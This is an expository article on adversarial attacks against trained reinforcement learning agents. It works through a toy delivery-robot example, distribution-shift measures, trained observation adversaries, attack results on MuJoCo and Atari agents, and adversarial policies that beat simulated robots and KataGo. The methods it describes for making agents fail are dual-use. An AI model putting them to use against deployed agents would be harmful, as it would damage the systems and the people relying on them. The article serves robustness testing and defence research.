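# Adversarial attacks on reinforcement learning agents and constraints on attack strength

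## Agents, returns and the distribution of visited states

An adversarial attack on a reinforcement learning agent is a deliberate attempt to make a trained agent fail at its task. The agent is a program that has learned by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more numerical rewards. Such agents play video games, steer simulated cars and control robots. Many do well under ordinary conditions but fail badly when something in their surroundings works against them. In much of the research, the attacker is a second learner, called the adversary, which earns a reward whenever the agent under attack, called the victim, does badly. The victim's behaviour stays fixed while the adversary learns.

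An adversary with no limits can make almost any agent fail, so we learn little from its success. Researchers therefore limit what the adversary may do, and the meaning of a test result depends on those limits. Some limits apply to each step separately, such as a maximum number of pixels the adversary may change. Others restrict what the agent could notice, or how much the attack may change the share of time the agent spends in each situation. A small example is enough to introduce the terms needed to state these limits exactly.

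### A robot on a raised track

In a simple example, a delivery robot drives along a raised track. At every step it is in one of two states, on the track or off it, and takes one of two actions, full speed or half speed. On the track, a step at full speed earns a reward of 1 and a step at half speed earns 0.5. At full speed the robot slips off with probability 1/36 per step, while at half speed it never slips. Once off the track, it stays off and earns nothing more.

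This is a complete Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, the probabilities of moving to each next state, and a starting point, here on the track. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Many real agents receive only an observation of the state, such as a camera image, which may be noisy or incomplete.

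A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always full speed" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin between full and half speed". The return is the sum of future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the value used for the robot from now on, a reward ten steps away is multiplied by about 0.35. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also interpret 1 − γ as the probability that play stops after each step. Their example is a Mars rover with γ = 0.95, whose battery has a 5% chance of failing after every move. Under this interpretation, the delivery robot's run lasts ten steps on average.

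### Where play spends its time

The state distribution d is the discounted share of time that play spends in each state:

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here P(s_t = s) is the probability that play is in state s at step t. The weights γ^t add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the factor 1 − γ makes the shares d(s) add up to 1. If play stops with probability 1 − γ after each step, d(s) is also the probability that the robot is in state s on its last step.

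Under the policy "always full speed", the robot is still on the track at step t with probability (35/36)^t. The formula then gives

d(on) = 0.1 × Σ (0.9 × 35/36)^t = 0.1 × Σ 0.875^t = 0.1 / 0.125 = 0.8,

which leaves d(off) = 0.2. A slip risk below 3% per step takes up a fifth of the discounted time, because every slip is permanent.

The state-action distribution counts the same time for each pair of state and action: d(s, a) = d(s) π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. It turns the return into a plain average. As *Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming* (2023) puts the identity,

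return = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ d(s, a) r(s, a),

where r(s, a) is the reward and the sum runs over all pairs. The derivation is short. The expected reward at step t is the sum over pairs of P(s_t = s, a_t = a) r(s, a). Multiply by γ^t, add up over all steps, and exchange the order of the two sums. What then multiplies each r(s, a) is d(s, a)/(1 − γ).

The full-speed robot's average reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and dividing by 0.1 gives a return of 8. The coin-tossing robot slips with probability 1/72 per step and spends 8/9 of its discounted time on the track, split equally between the two speeds. Its average reward is 4/9 × 1 + 4/9 × 0.5 = 2/3, for a return of about 6.7. A robot that always drives at half speed never falls, and its return is 5. Full speed is the best policy as long as nobody interferes.

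A cap on an attack can limit changes to the state distribution or to the state-action distribution, and the choice matters. If guard rails kept the robot from ever falling off the track, its state distribution would be the same at full speed and half speed, but its return would be 10 at full speed and 5 at half speed. An adversary that could switch the robot from full speed to half speed would therefore halve the return and change the state-action distribution without changing the state distribution.

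These quantities are often called "occupancy" or "visitation". Some authors leave out the factor 1 − γ. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses both versions, calling the one that sums to 1 a distribution and the other a measure.

### Adding a second player

A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, extends the Markov decision process to several players. Each player has its own actions and reward, and the next state depends on the current state and all players' actions. Shapley introduced these games, according to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*. Littman (1994) proposed them in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* as the setting for learners that share an environment.

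Now suppose a second vehicle can either keep clear of the robot or crowd it. Crowding raises the risk of slipping from 1/36 to 1/6 at full speed but does not change it at half speed. If the second vehicle always crowds, the full-speed robot's share of time on the track drops to 0.1/(1 − 0.9 × 5/6) = 0.4, and its return halves to 4.

The game is zero-sum if one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, which here means that the second vehicle's reward is the robot's reward with the sign reversed. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* that once an attacker takes over one player to hurt another, a zero-sum game describes the situation even if the players previously cooperated.

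In a zero-sum game, how well a policy does depends on the opponent. Littman follows game theory and judges each policy by its result against the opponent it does worst against. By that standard the robot should drive at half speed, which guarantees a return of 5, while full speed guarantees only 4. If a victim learned to drive at full speed on an empty track and its policy is now fixed, it cannot switch to half speed when another vehicle crowds it.

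Littman measured this kind of weakness in a small soccer game on a four-by-five grid. Two policies trained with Q-learning, a standard learning method, won more than 99% of their games against an opponent that moved at random. When Littman held each policy fixed and trained a challenger against it, neither policy won a game. Q-learning had produced deterministic policies, which always make the same move in the same position, and in this game every deterministic attack has a perfect defence. Two policies trained for the worst case still won 35% and 37.5% of their games against their own challengers.

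### Three ways to measure a shift

The state distribution is d without an attack and d' under attack. For the full-speed robot, d assigns probability 0.8 to being on the track and 0.2 to being off it, and crowding changes these to 0.4 and 0.6. Several measures can express this change as a single number, and they can give very different results.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences. For the robot, this is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) gives an equivalent definition, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It measures how much probability has moved, but not where it went. Some papers omit the factor of one half, which doubles every value, so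 comparing bounds from different papers requires checking which definition each one uses.

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. Its value depends on the order of the distributions. Averaging over attacked play gives

KL(d' ‖ d) = 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2) ≈ 0.38,

and averaging over normal play gives KL(d ‖ d') ≈ 0.33. Because it works with ratios, KL divergence is very sensitive to outcomes that are rare in normal play. It is infinite if the attack ever produces an outcome that normal play rules out. It also adds up over independent samples, as Gibbs and Su note: ten independent draws from the robot's attacked distribution carry ten times 0.38. This makes it a natural measure of how fast evidence of an attack builds up. The successive states of a single run are not independent, though, so that simple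 addition does not carry over to them directly.

Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart the outcomes are. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the floor is 1 metre below the track, moving 0.4 of the probability from the track to the floor gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.4 metres. If the floor is 10 metres below, the distance is 4 metres. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that total variation is the special case in which any two different outcomes are exactly one unit apart.

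The table compares the crowded robot with one that never falls in normal play and spends 1% of its time off the track under attack.

| Measure | On-track share falls from 0.8 to 0.4 | On-track share falls from 1 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| KL(d' ‖ d), averaged over attacked play | 0.38 | infinite |
| KL(d ‖ d'), averaged over normal play | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Wasserstein, 1 metre drop | 0.4 m | 0.01 m |
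| Wasserstein, 10 metre drop | 4 m | 0.1 m |

A cap of 0.05 on total variation would allow the second attack, but any finite cap on KL(d' ‖ d) would forbid it. If the fall destroys an expensive robot, neither measure is much use for estimating the cost.

### Where an adversary can act

An adversary can interfere with a trained agent in four ways. It can change the agent's observations, such as the camera image the robot uses to steer. It can change the actions, so that a command for half speed reaches the motors as full speed. It can change the forces or dynamics of the world, by pushing the robot or making the track slippery. Or it can act as another player, like the crowding vehicle, without altering the robot's sensors, motors or physics.

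Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) observe in their survey, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, that a false observation affects the future only if it changes the agent's decision. It leaves the true state of the world unchanged, so an agent that still takes the right action loses nothing. Altered dynamics directly change the next state, and therefore everything that follows, even if the agent reacts perfectly. The survey also classes altered actions as changes to the dynamics, because the world then responds to an action the agent did not choose.

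Attacks also differ in the access they require. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists false observations among the most heavily studied attacks, but in practice these attacks require access to the victim's sensors or data. In Liu and colleagues' air traffic control example, an attacker would need access to the sensor or the communication system to falsify radar readings, but could interfere from outside with a commercial drone. Tampering with an agent's rewards or data while it is still learning is a separate problem outside this subject.

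### From single images to long runs of play

The research grew out of work on image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to see. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied such changes to agents that play Atari video games from the screen image. They trained agents on four games with three learning algorithms, then altered the images that the trained agents received. Changing each pixel by at most 0.001, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, often cut the score by half or more. A change that small disappears when the image is stored in the usual 8-bit format. The attack usually still worked, though less well, when the researchers computed the changes on a different agent trained for the same game. Schott and colleagues credit Behzadan and Munir with a similar demonstration on one type of agent earlier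 that year.

Attacking an agent differs from attacking a classifier because an agent's errors affect its later inputs. Mislabeling one photograph doesn't change the next one a classifier receives, but a wrong action puts an agent in a different state, perhaps one it never met in training, where further errors are more likely.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quantify the effect for programs that learn by copying an expert. If a program errs with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes when it acts on its own for T steps. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that bound is 10, compared with an expected 0.1 if mistakes had no influence on later states. Some tasks do show this quadratic growth, but it is a worst case. Ross and colleagues show that suitable training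 makes the growth roughly linear in T where the expert could get back to familiar states within a few steps of a mistake. For actions that vary continuously, such as steering angles, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs tasks in which an early error grows exponentially with the number of steps, up to a ceiling.

These results concern mistakes made without an adversary. An adversary can do more damage than random mistakes would by choosing the states where a mistake is hardest to undo. The damage may also appear only many steps after the interference, and Wu and colleagues note that this delay makes the effect of an attack harder to evaluate.

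How much a given interference lowers the victim's return therefore depends heavily on whether the victim can recover. Crowding adds 5/36, or about 0.14, to the full-speed robot's slip risk at each step. If a fallen robot cannot get back on the track, this shifts the state distribution by 0.4 in total variation and halves the return, from 8 to 4. If a ramp gives a fallen robot an even chance of getting back on at each step, the same crowding shifts the distribution by only 0.17 and lowers the return from about 9.6 to 7.9.

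## How an adversary is trained against a fixed agent

The delivery robot and the second vehicle on its track are players in a two-player game. If the robot's policy never changes, its reactions are a fixed part of the second vehicle's environment, like the slipperiness of the track. The second vehicle then faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and any standard reinforcement learning method can search for the vehicle's best policy.

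### Folding the victim into the environment

Suppose the victim takes action a in state s while the adversary takes action b. Let p(s'|s, a, b) be the probability that the next state is s', and r(s, a, b) the victim's reward. Averaging over the victim's fixed policy π removes a from both:

p_adv(s'|s, b) = Σ_a π(a|s) p(s'|s, a, b)

r_adv(s, b) = −Σ_a π(a|s) r(s, a, b)

These are the transition and reward functions of a one-player problem. While the full-speed robot is on the track, the second vehicle earns −1 per step whether it crowds or keeps clear. Crowding makes a fall more likely, and a fall ends the robot's rewards, so the best policy is always to crowd. That policy's return is −4, the negative of the robot's return. Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries of this kind, which act only as another player.

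An attack on observations also needs a set of states that the adversary may show the victim. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) adds this set, B(s), to the usual Markov decision process and calls the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process. B(s) usually contains states close to the true state s, such as sensor readings within a certain error. The adversary sees s and shows the victim some ŝ from B(s). The victim acts as if ŝ were true, but the environment transitions from s.

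The adversary's actions are now the false states themselves. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, write the resulting one-player problem compactly:

p_adv(s'|s, ŝ) = Σ_a π(a|ŝ) p(s'|s, a)

r_adv(s, ŝ) = −Σ_a π(a|ŝ) r(s, a)

The false state appears only in π, the victim's choice of action. Zhang and colleagues also let the reward depend on the next state. For a given next state, the adversary's reward is minus the average of the victim's reward over its possible actions, with each action weighted by the probability that the victim takes it and reaches that state.

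Suppose the delivery robot drives at full speed when its camera shows the track and at half speed when it shows the floor. While the robot is on the track, a true picture gives the adversary a reward of −1 and a 1/36 chance of a fall, whereas a false picture of the floor gives −0.5 and no chance of a fall. The adversary's best attack is to show the floor at every step, which cuts the robot's return from 8 to 5 and, as a side effect, keeps it from falling.

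In their proof, Zhang and colleagues keep the adversary inside B(s) by giving it a large negative reward C for showing the agent any other state. This penalty has to outweigh everything the adversary could gain later. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, any C below −10 is enough, because the adversary's total discounted reward never falls below −10 if it stays inside B(s). Practical implementations skip the penalty and clip each false observation to the allowed range.

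Since the adversary's problem is an ordinary decision process, known results carry over. A best attack exists, and it never needs to randomise. If V(s) is the victim's return from state s under that attack, then

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a|ŝ) [r(s, a) + γ Σ_s' p(s'|s, a) V(s')].

In a small problem we can solve this exactly. We start with any guess for V, put it into the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 the error falls below 1% of its starting size within 44 rounds.

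Training the victim against a fixed adversary is harder. The robot would still face an ordinary Markov decision process if the adversary were a second vehicle with a fixed policy. But a robot that receives false observations no longer knows the true state, so its best action may depend on everything it has seen so far. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows this in a small grid world with traps. The agent's policy was an exact table that reached the goal every time without interference, but an adversary that could shift the reported position by one cell repeatedly sent it into a trap. The agent used no neural network, so the weakness lay in the policy itself. A policy with memory earned almost the full reward under the same attack.

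The reduction also requires the victim's policy to depend only on its current observation. If the victim has a memory, that memory becomes part of the state, and an adversary that cannot read it has incomplete information about the state.

### Short-sighted and planned attacks

The attacks that Huang and colleagues applied to Atari agents treat each image separately. They use the gradient of the victim's network, which measures how each pixel affects the output, to find the alteration that most disturbs the current action. A trained adversary instead maximises its return over the whole run. The two methods can produce very different false observations, as a three-state version of the robot's world shows.

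The robot can be on a wide track, on a narrow track beside it, or on the floor. It never slips on the wide track. It has three actions:

- Full speed earns 1. On the narrow track, the robot then falls to the floor at the end of the step.
- Half speed earns 0.5 and is safe on both tracks.
- Switching moves the robot from one track to the other and earns 1.

If the victim is on the floor, it earns nothing and stays there. Its policy is sensible. It goes at full speed when it sees the wide track, switches when it sees the narrow track, and goes at half speed when it sees the floor. Starting on the wide track, it earns 1 per step, for a return of 10.

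The adversary may show any of the three states. The table gives its options while the robot is on the wide track.

| State shown | Robot's action | Reward now | Return if the attack then stops | Return if the best attack then continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide track | Full speed | 1 | 10 | 2.71 |
| Floor | Half speed | 0.5 | 9.5 | 2.21 |
| Narrow track | Switch | 1 | 10 | 1.9 |

A short-sighted adversary shows the floor at every step because that is the only choice that reduces the robot's immediate reward. The return drops to 5. The planning adversary first shows the narrow track, and the robot switches tracks without losing any reward. The adversary then shows the wide track, so the robot drives at full speed along the narrow one and falls. The robot has earned 1 on each of two steps, for a return of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9.

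The planned attack reduces the robot's reward more than the short-sighted one only over a horizon of five or more steps. Over the first four steps alone, constant half speed does more damage than the fall, leaving the robot with 1.72 instead of 1.9. The short-sighted attack leaves the state distribution unchanged, with the robot always on the wide track, whereas under the planned attack the robot spends 81% of the discounted time on the floor.

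Many gradient attacks look ahead in a limited way, using a critic, a network that estimates the return following each action, to search for the false observation whose action has the lowest estimate. This doesn't help here because an ordinary critic estimates the return if the victim is left undisturbed after that action. Those returns are in the fourth column of the table, and by that measure the floor still looks like the most damaging choice. An attack that only tries to change the action as much as possible cannot rank the two false pictures, because both are certain to change the action.

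The critic has to assume that the attack will continue. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) trains such a critic against a fixed policy, for an adversary that changes actions. At each step, the adversary makes whichever small change to the victim's action gives the lowest estimated return. If the critic is exact, choosing one step at a time is the same as planning ahead, because each estimate already includes the effects of future attacks.

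Short-sighted attacks are still often strong. On the robot's original slippery track, showing the floor does the most harm at the current step and is also the best long-run plan. Researchers also keep improving one-step attacks. *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack whose gradients shift the victim's whole distribution over actions, where earlier methods target a single sampled action. In three simulated driving tasks, the attack cut the average reward from 26.0 to 20.0, from 42.1 to 33.4 and from 9.1 to 5.4. It beat seven other gradient attacks, but the comparison included no trained adversary, so it doesn't show how much planning would have added.

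### The training loop

The formulas for the one-player problem contain the victim's policy π and the environment's probabilities p, but the adversary doesn't need to know either. Each step of play against the victim is already a sample from p_adv. Training works like this:

1. Run the victim in its environment while the adversary interferes according to its current policy.
2. Record each state, the adversary's action, the next state, and the victim's reward with its sign reversed.
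3. Update the adversary with a standard policy-gradient method, which makes actions more likely if they led to higher returns than expected, and less likely if they led to lower ones.
4. Repeat with the updated adversary.

Against the full-speed robot, an untrained vehicle that crowds on half of its steps at random lowers the return from 8 to about 5.3. Training then makes the vehicle crowd more often, until the return approaches 4. Zhang and colleagues use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that keeps each update small, and stop after a set number of rounds. Other learning methods also work. In November 2026, *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* tested a new defence by freezing the defended agent and training a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns a value for each action, to attack it.

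This training loop does not show whether the adversary has reached the best possible attack, because the learning curve can also flatten when the adversary is stuck on a weaker one.

### What the adversary needs to know about the victim

The basic training loop requires only that the adversary can run the victim. An adversary acting as another player observes the victim's moves and learns from the rewards. The observation adversary of Zhang and colleagues must also read the true state and change the victim's input, but it doesn't need access to the internals of the victim's network. The main difficulty is that training may take millions of steps of play, which in practice requires a simulator.

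Other attacks query the victim's network before each real step. The attacker submits trial observations, sees how the output changes, and sends the victim the most damaging observation. This requires a copy of the victim or some other way to see its outputs without taking a real step.

Gradient attacks usually need the victim's weights. An attacker without them can compute the attack on a substitute network and then use it on the victim. Such attacks usually transferred in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

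*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attacker with even less information. It has only recordings of the task done safely, which may come from a different controller. It uses these to train a substitute for the victim and a model of the safety constraints, then tests every candidate perturbation on these two models. It therefore doesn't need the victim's weights or any trial queries, but it still needs physical access to alter what the victim observes at every control step.

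### Learned adversaries in 2021

The first strong results for learned observation adversaries are five years old and concern small agents in simulation. Zhang and colleagues attacked agents in four MuJoCo tasks, in which a simulated body learns to move forward. The adversary could shift each normalised sensor reading by at most a fixed amount, between 0.05 and 0.15 depending on the task. The strongest earlier attack, Robust Sarsa, trains a critic for the fixed victim and follows the critic's gradient one step at a time. It could make a four-legged "ant" almost stop, while the learned adversary made the ant run backwards and score below zero.

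This method is hard to apply to images because the adversary's action is a complete false observation. For a video game, the adversary has to learn to output a whole picture. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, avoid this by searching over changes to the victim's policy. Any observation attack affects the victim only by replacing its action probabilities π(·|s) with π(·|ŝ). An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the space of these probabilities is much smaller than the space of images.

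Sun and colleagues prove that at least one of the strongest attacks always pushes the action probabilities as far as the budget allows in some direction. The adversary therefore only has to learn which direction to push in each state. Their method splits the work between two parts:

- The "director" learns by reinforcement learning. It picks a direction, such as "more left, less right", or names a target action if the victim always takes its top-rated one.
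- The "actor" does no reinforcement learning. It uses the victim's weights to find an allowed observation that moves the probabilities as far as possible in that direction.

The table shows average scores per episode for the same ordinary PPO victims under each attack.

| Task | No attack | Random noise | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary | Director and actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
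| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

The difference was larger in Atari games. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, a DQN victim scored 21 without an attack and 20 against the older learned adversary. The director and actor lowered its score to −21 by changing pixels by at most 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1. In RoadRunner, they lowered the score from about 46,000 to 0, while the older method lowered it to about 44,000. Like the smallest changes in Huang and colleagues' tests, most of these would be lost to rounding in an 8-bit image, so the adversary must be able to alter the pixel values after the image has been loaded.

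Planning didn't always make much difference. In Seaquest, another Atari game, the director and actor left the DQN victim with 2,304 points. A one-step gradient attack left it with 2,337, a difference well within the spread of the results.

### What "optimal" promises

Sun and colleagues say that an attack has an "optimal formulation" if every exact solution of its objective is a strongest possible attack within the budget. Their method and the older learned adversary both meet this definition. Meeting it doesn't guarantee that a particular training run will find an exact solution, because deep reinforcement learning approximates policies with neural networks, trains for a limited time and can settle on a mediocre policy. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when they describe their trained adversary.

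The MuJoCo scores show how far a trained adversary can fall short of the strongest attack. If both methods had found that attack, their scores would have matched on each task. Instead, the older method missed it by at least 1,700 points on Ant, and the newer one missed it by about 300 or more on HalfCheetah. In the Atari game Boxing, the older method left the victim with 94 points, compared with 95 under random noise. Someone who had run only that attack might have called the agent robust, but the director and actor cut its score to 19 with the same budget.

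The return a victim earns against a trained adversary is therefore only an upper bound on its worst-case return within the budget. If the adversary fails to lower the return, the victim may be robust or the adversary may be badly trained. For example, an Ant agent trained in alternation with a learned adversary scored 3,765 against that type of attack but only 220 against the director and actor.

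Testers can reduce the risk of missing a weakness by training many adversaries and reporting the most damaging one, though they may still miss some. For their final robustness scores, Zhang and colleagues ran hundreds of adversaries against each agent, across six types of attack.

### Agents with learned world models

Recent work studies agents that learn a world model, an internal model of how their surroundings change. Agents in the Dreamer family compress each camera image, combine it with a running memory, and choose actions based on the result. A false image can therefore affect decisions long after it has gone. The memory can also reduce the effect of a brief disturbance, because each image is only part of what the agent acts on.

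In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that damping makes frame-by-frame attacks weak against DreamerV3. They computed 600 separate perturbations using the victim's critic and found that most were combinations of a few shared patterns. Their attack keeps 32 of these patterns and adjusts only how strongly each appears. On a simulated walking task, it lowered the score by 26%, compared with 13% for a search over all pixels and 7% for 32 random patterns. In Pong, it lowered the score from 21 to 3.

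Smoothing the perturbation over time mainly made the attack less jittery. Without smoothing, the walking score fell by 27%, slightly more than with it, so the gain in strength came from the choice of patterns.

This attack uses gradients and does not train an adversary, but the comparison included Sun and colleagues' method, which does. In Pong, that method lowered DreamerV3's score only to 17, even with about 470 times the pixel budget that had lowered a DQN victim's score to −21. World-model agents may be much harder to attack, or a method designed for victims without memory may need changes to work on them. One episode for each of five random seeds is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

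The timing of an attack matters more when the agent has a memory. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested four Dreamer-style agents on 20 control tasks, attacking all frames, only the first or second half of a run, or one frame in every few. Early and frequent perturbations did the most harm. Attacks on an agent's value estimates or memory could be as damaging as attacks on its actions, so a test that targets only the actions can miss serious weaknesses.

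Poorly tuned attacks are a problem here too. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) automates the tuning. It starts from settings that worked on similar tasks, tries them in full runs, and uses the results to choose the next ones. Against DreamerV3, it roughly doubled the normalised drop in reward compared with a baseline, from 0.50 to 1.03 on Atari games and from 0.32 to 0.68 on control tasks. It could also change the perturbation size, so some of this gain may come from larger perturbations rather than better use of the same budget.

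## Adversaries that act only as another player

An adversary that acts only as another player needs a place in the game but no access to the victim's sensors or data. It makes ordinary moves, and the victim observes them accurately. Researchers call its policy an adversarial policy if it is trained to make one particular victim fail.

A strong opponent plays well enough to beat most of the players it meets, whereas an adversarial policy wins by leading its victim into errors and may lose to a beginner who doesn't make them. The vehicle that crowds the delivery robot is closer to a strong opponent, because crowding makes a robot at full speed more likely to slip, whatever its policy.

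### Simulated robots that lose to a fallen opponent

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked agents that play four games between simulated robots. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. In Sumo Humans and Sumo Ants, two robots try to knock each other down or out of a round arena. Each agent senses its own joints and the position of its opponent's joints.

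Other researchers had trained the victims for 680 to 1,360 million steps by self-play, in which agents learn by playing against copies or earlier versions of themselves and their opponents. Gleave and colleagues froze the victims and trained each adversary with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% as long. The adversary received a single reward at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. It had no access to the victim's network. Training took about eight hours on four processor cores.

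In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary lies contorted on the ground and never stands up, and the runner falls over without being touched. The adversary won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. The adversaries in Kick and Defend also never stand up, and they beat the typical victim more often than normal opponents did.

The attack was less reliable in the sumo games. A humanoid that falls over loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the arena. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best normal opponents did. It did poorly in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the adversary controls fewer of the victim's inputs in the ant game (15) than in the humanoid game (24). But a four-legged ant is also harder to topple than a humanoid,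 so the comparison doesn't show whether the inputs are the cause.

### Blindfolding the runner

To find out how the adversary wins, Gleave and colleagues hid it from the runner by replacing the runner's readings of the blocker's position with fixed values from a typical starting position. They left the adversary unchanged. The table shows how often the blocker won.

| Runner | Against the normal blocker | Against the adversary |
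|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Cannot see the blocker | 78% | 1% |

When the runner cannot see its opponent, it does worse against a normal blocker but wins 99% of games against the adversary. The adversary therefore barely obstructs the runner physically, and its advantage comes from how the runner reacts to seeing it. Extra information never harms an ideal decision-maker, who can always ignore it, but a trained network may have learned to react badly to it.

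Gleave and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar behavior alone makes the victim fail, using opponents that moved at random and opponents that didn't move at all. These opponents won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games. In Kick and Defend they won 30% to 50%, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the failures there.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the activity inside a victim's network during normal games, then measured how unusual the activity became against other opponents. The adversary caused the most unusual activity, but the random opponent came close. The random opponent almost never won in most of these games, so unfamiliar states alone don't explain the victim's failures. The adversary has to find the particular states that the victim handles badly, so shifts of the same size in the state distribution can be harmless or very harmful.

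Training the runner further against the adversary reduced the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first had. The new adversary relied on physical contact, lying where the runner would trip over it.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go

The robots were far from the best possible players, and a more capable agent might not have such weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go.

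KataGo combines a neural network with search. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimated chance of winning. The search explores possible continuations one position at a time, and each step is called a visit. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

The adversary has a similar design, but its network starts from random weights. In self-play, a program's search can predict the opponent's replies with the program's own network because the opponent is a copy of itself. Those predictions would be wrong for the adversary, so whenever its search reaches one of the victim's turns, it queries a frozen copy of KataGo's network and samples a reply. It must be able to run the network but doesn't need to read the weights. The sampled replies only approximate KataGo's play because they leave out its search. Simulating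 that search exactly would multiply the computation by the number of visits KataGo makes.

A random network loses almost every game against KataGo at full strength, which makes learning difficult. Wang and colleagues therefore started with an early version of KataGo that used no search. As the adversary's win rate rose, they moved to later versions and then increased the search, up to 131,072 visits per move. The adversary learned only from its own turns, so it would not simply imitate KataGo.

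Their first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules, and won 99.9% of games. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games. A new adversary trained against the corrected program found a deeper weakness.

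This second adversary lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring and captures it by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The table shows how often the adversary beat KataGo without the added rule. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

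| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With only 50 games, the true rate at ten million visits could plausibly be from just under 60% to just over 80%. Ten million visits is about 76 times as much search as the adversary faced in training, and it takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

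More search reduces the weakness. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move at 1,600 visits and let it search longer. At 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But an adversary trained against deeper search set traps that took longer to close. An average of 8.4 moves passed between KataGo's last chance and the capture, compared with 6.4 for an earlier adversary. In five positions from games that KataGo lost at one million visits, it did not find a saving move even at a billion visits.

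Against people, the same adversary plays like a beginner. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it, and over more than 2,300 games on a public server it earned a novice rank of about 17 kyu. It was at some disadvantage because it still used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves, but Wang and colleagues doubt that an accurate model of those opponents would have helped much.

The adversary's losses to novices rule out the explanation that it beat KataGo by being a better Go player. A more efficient training method could in principle have produced a better player, even though training the adversary took only about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

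People can also learn the attack. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an enormous advantage. Later repairs stopped the original adversary but not newly trained ones, according to the researchers' project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

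### Why self-play leaves gaps

In self-play, each player trains to beat the other. In theory, this would prevent such weaknesses if training reached an equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can do better by changing only its own. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees its player a minimum result against every opponent, including one trained to beat it.

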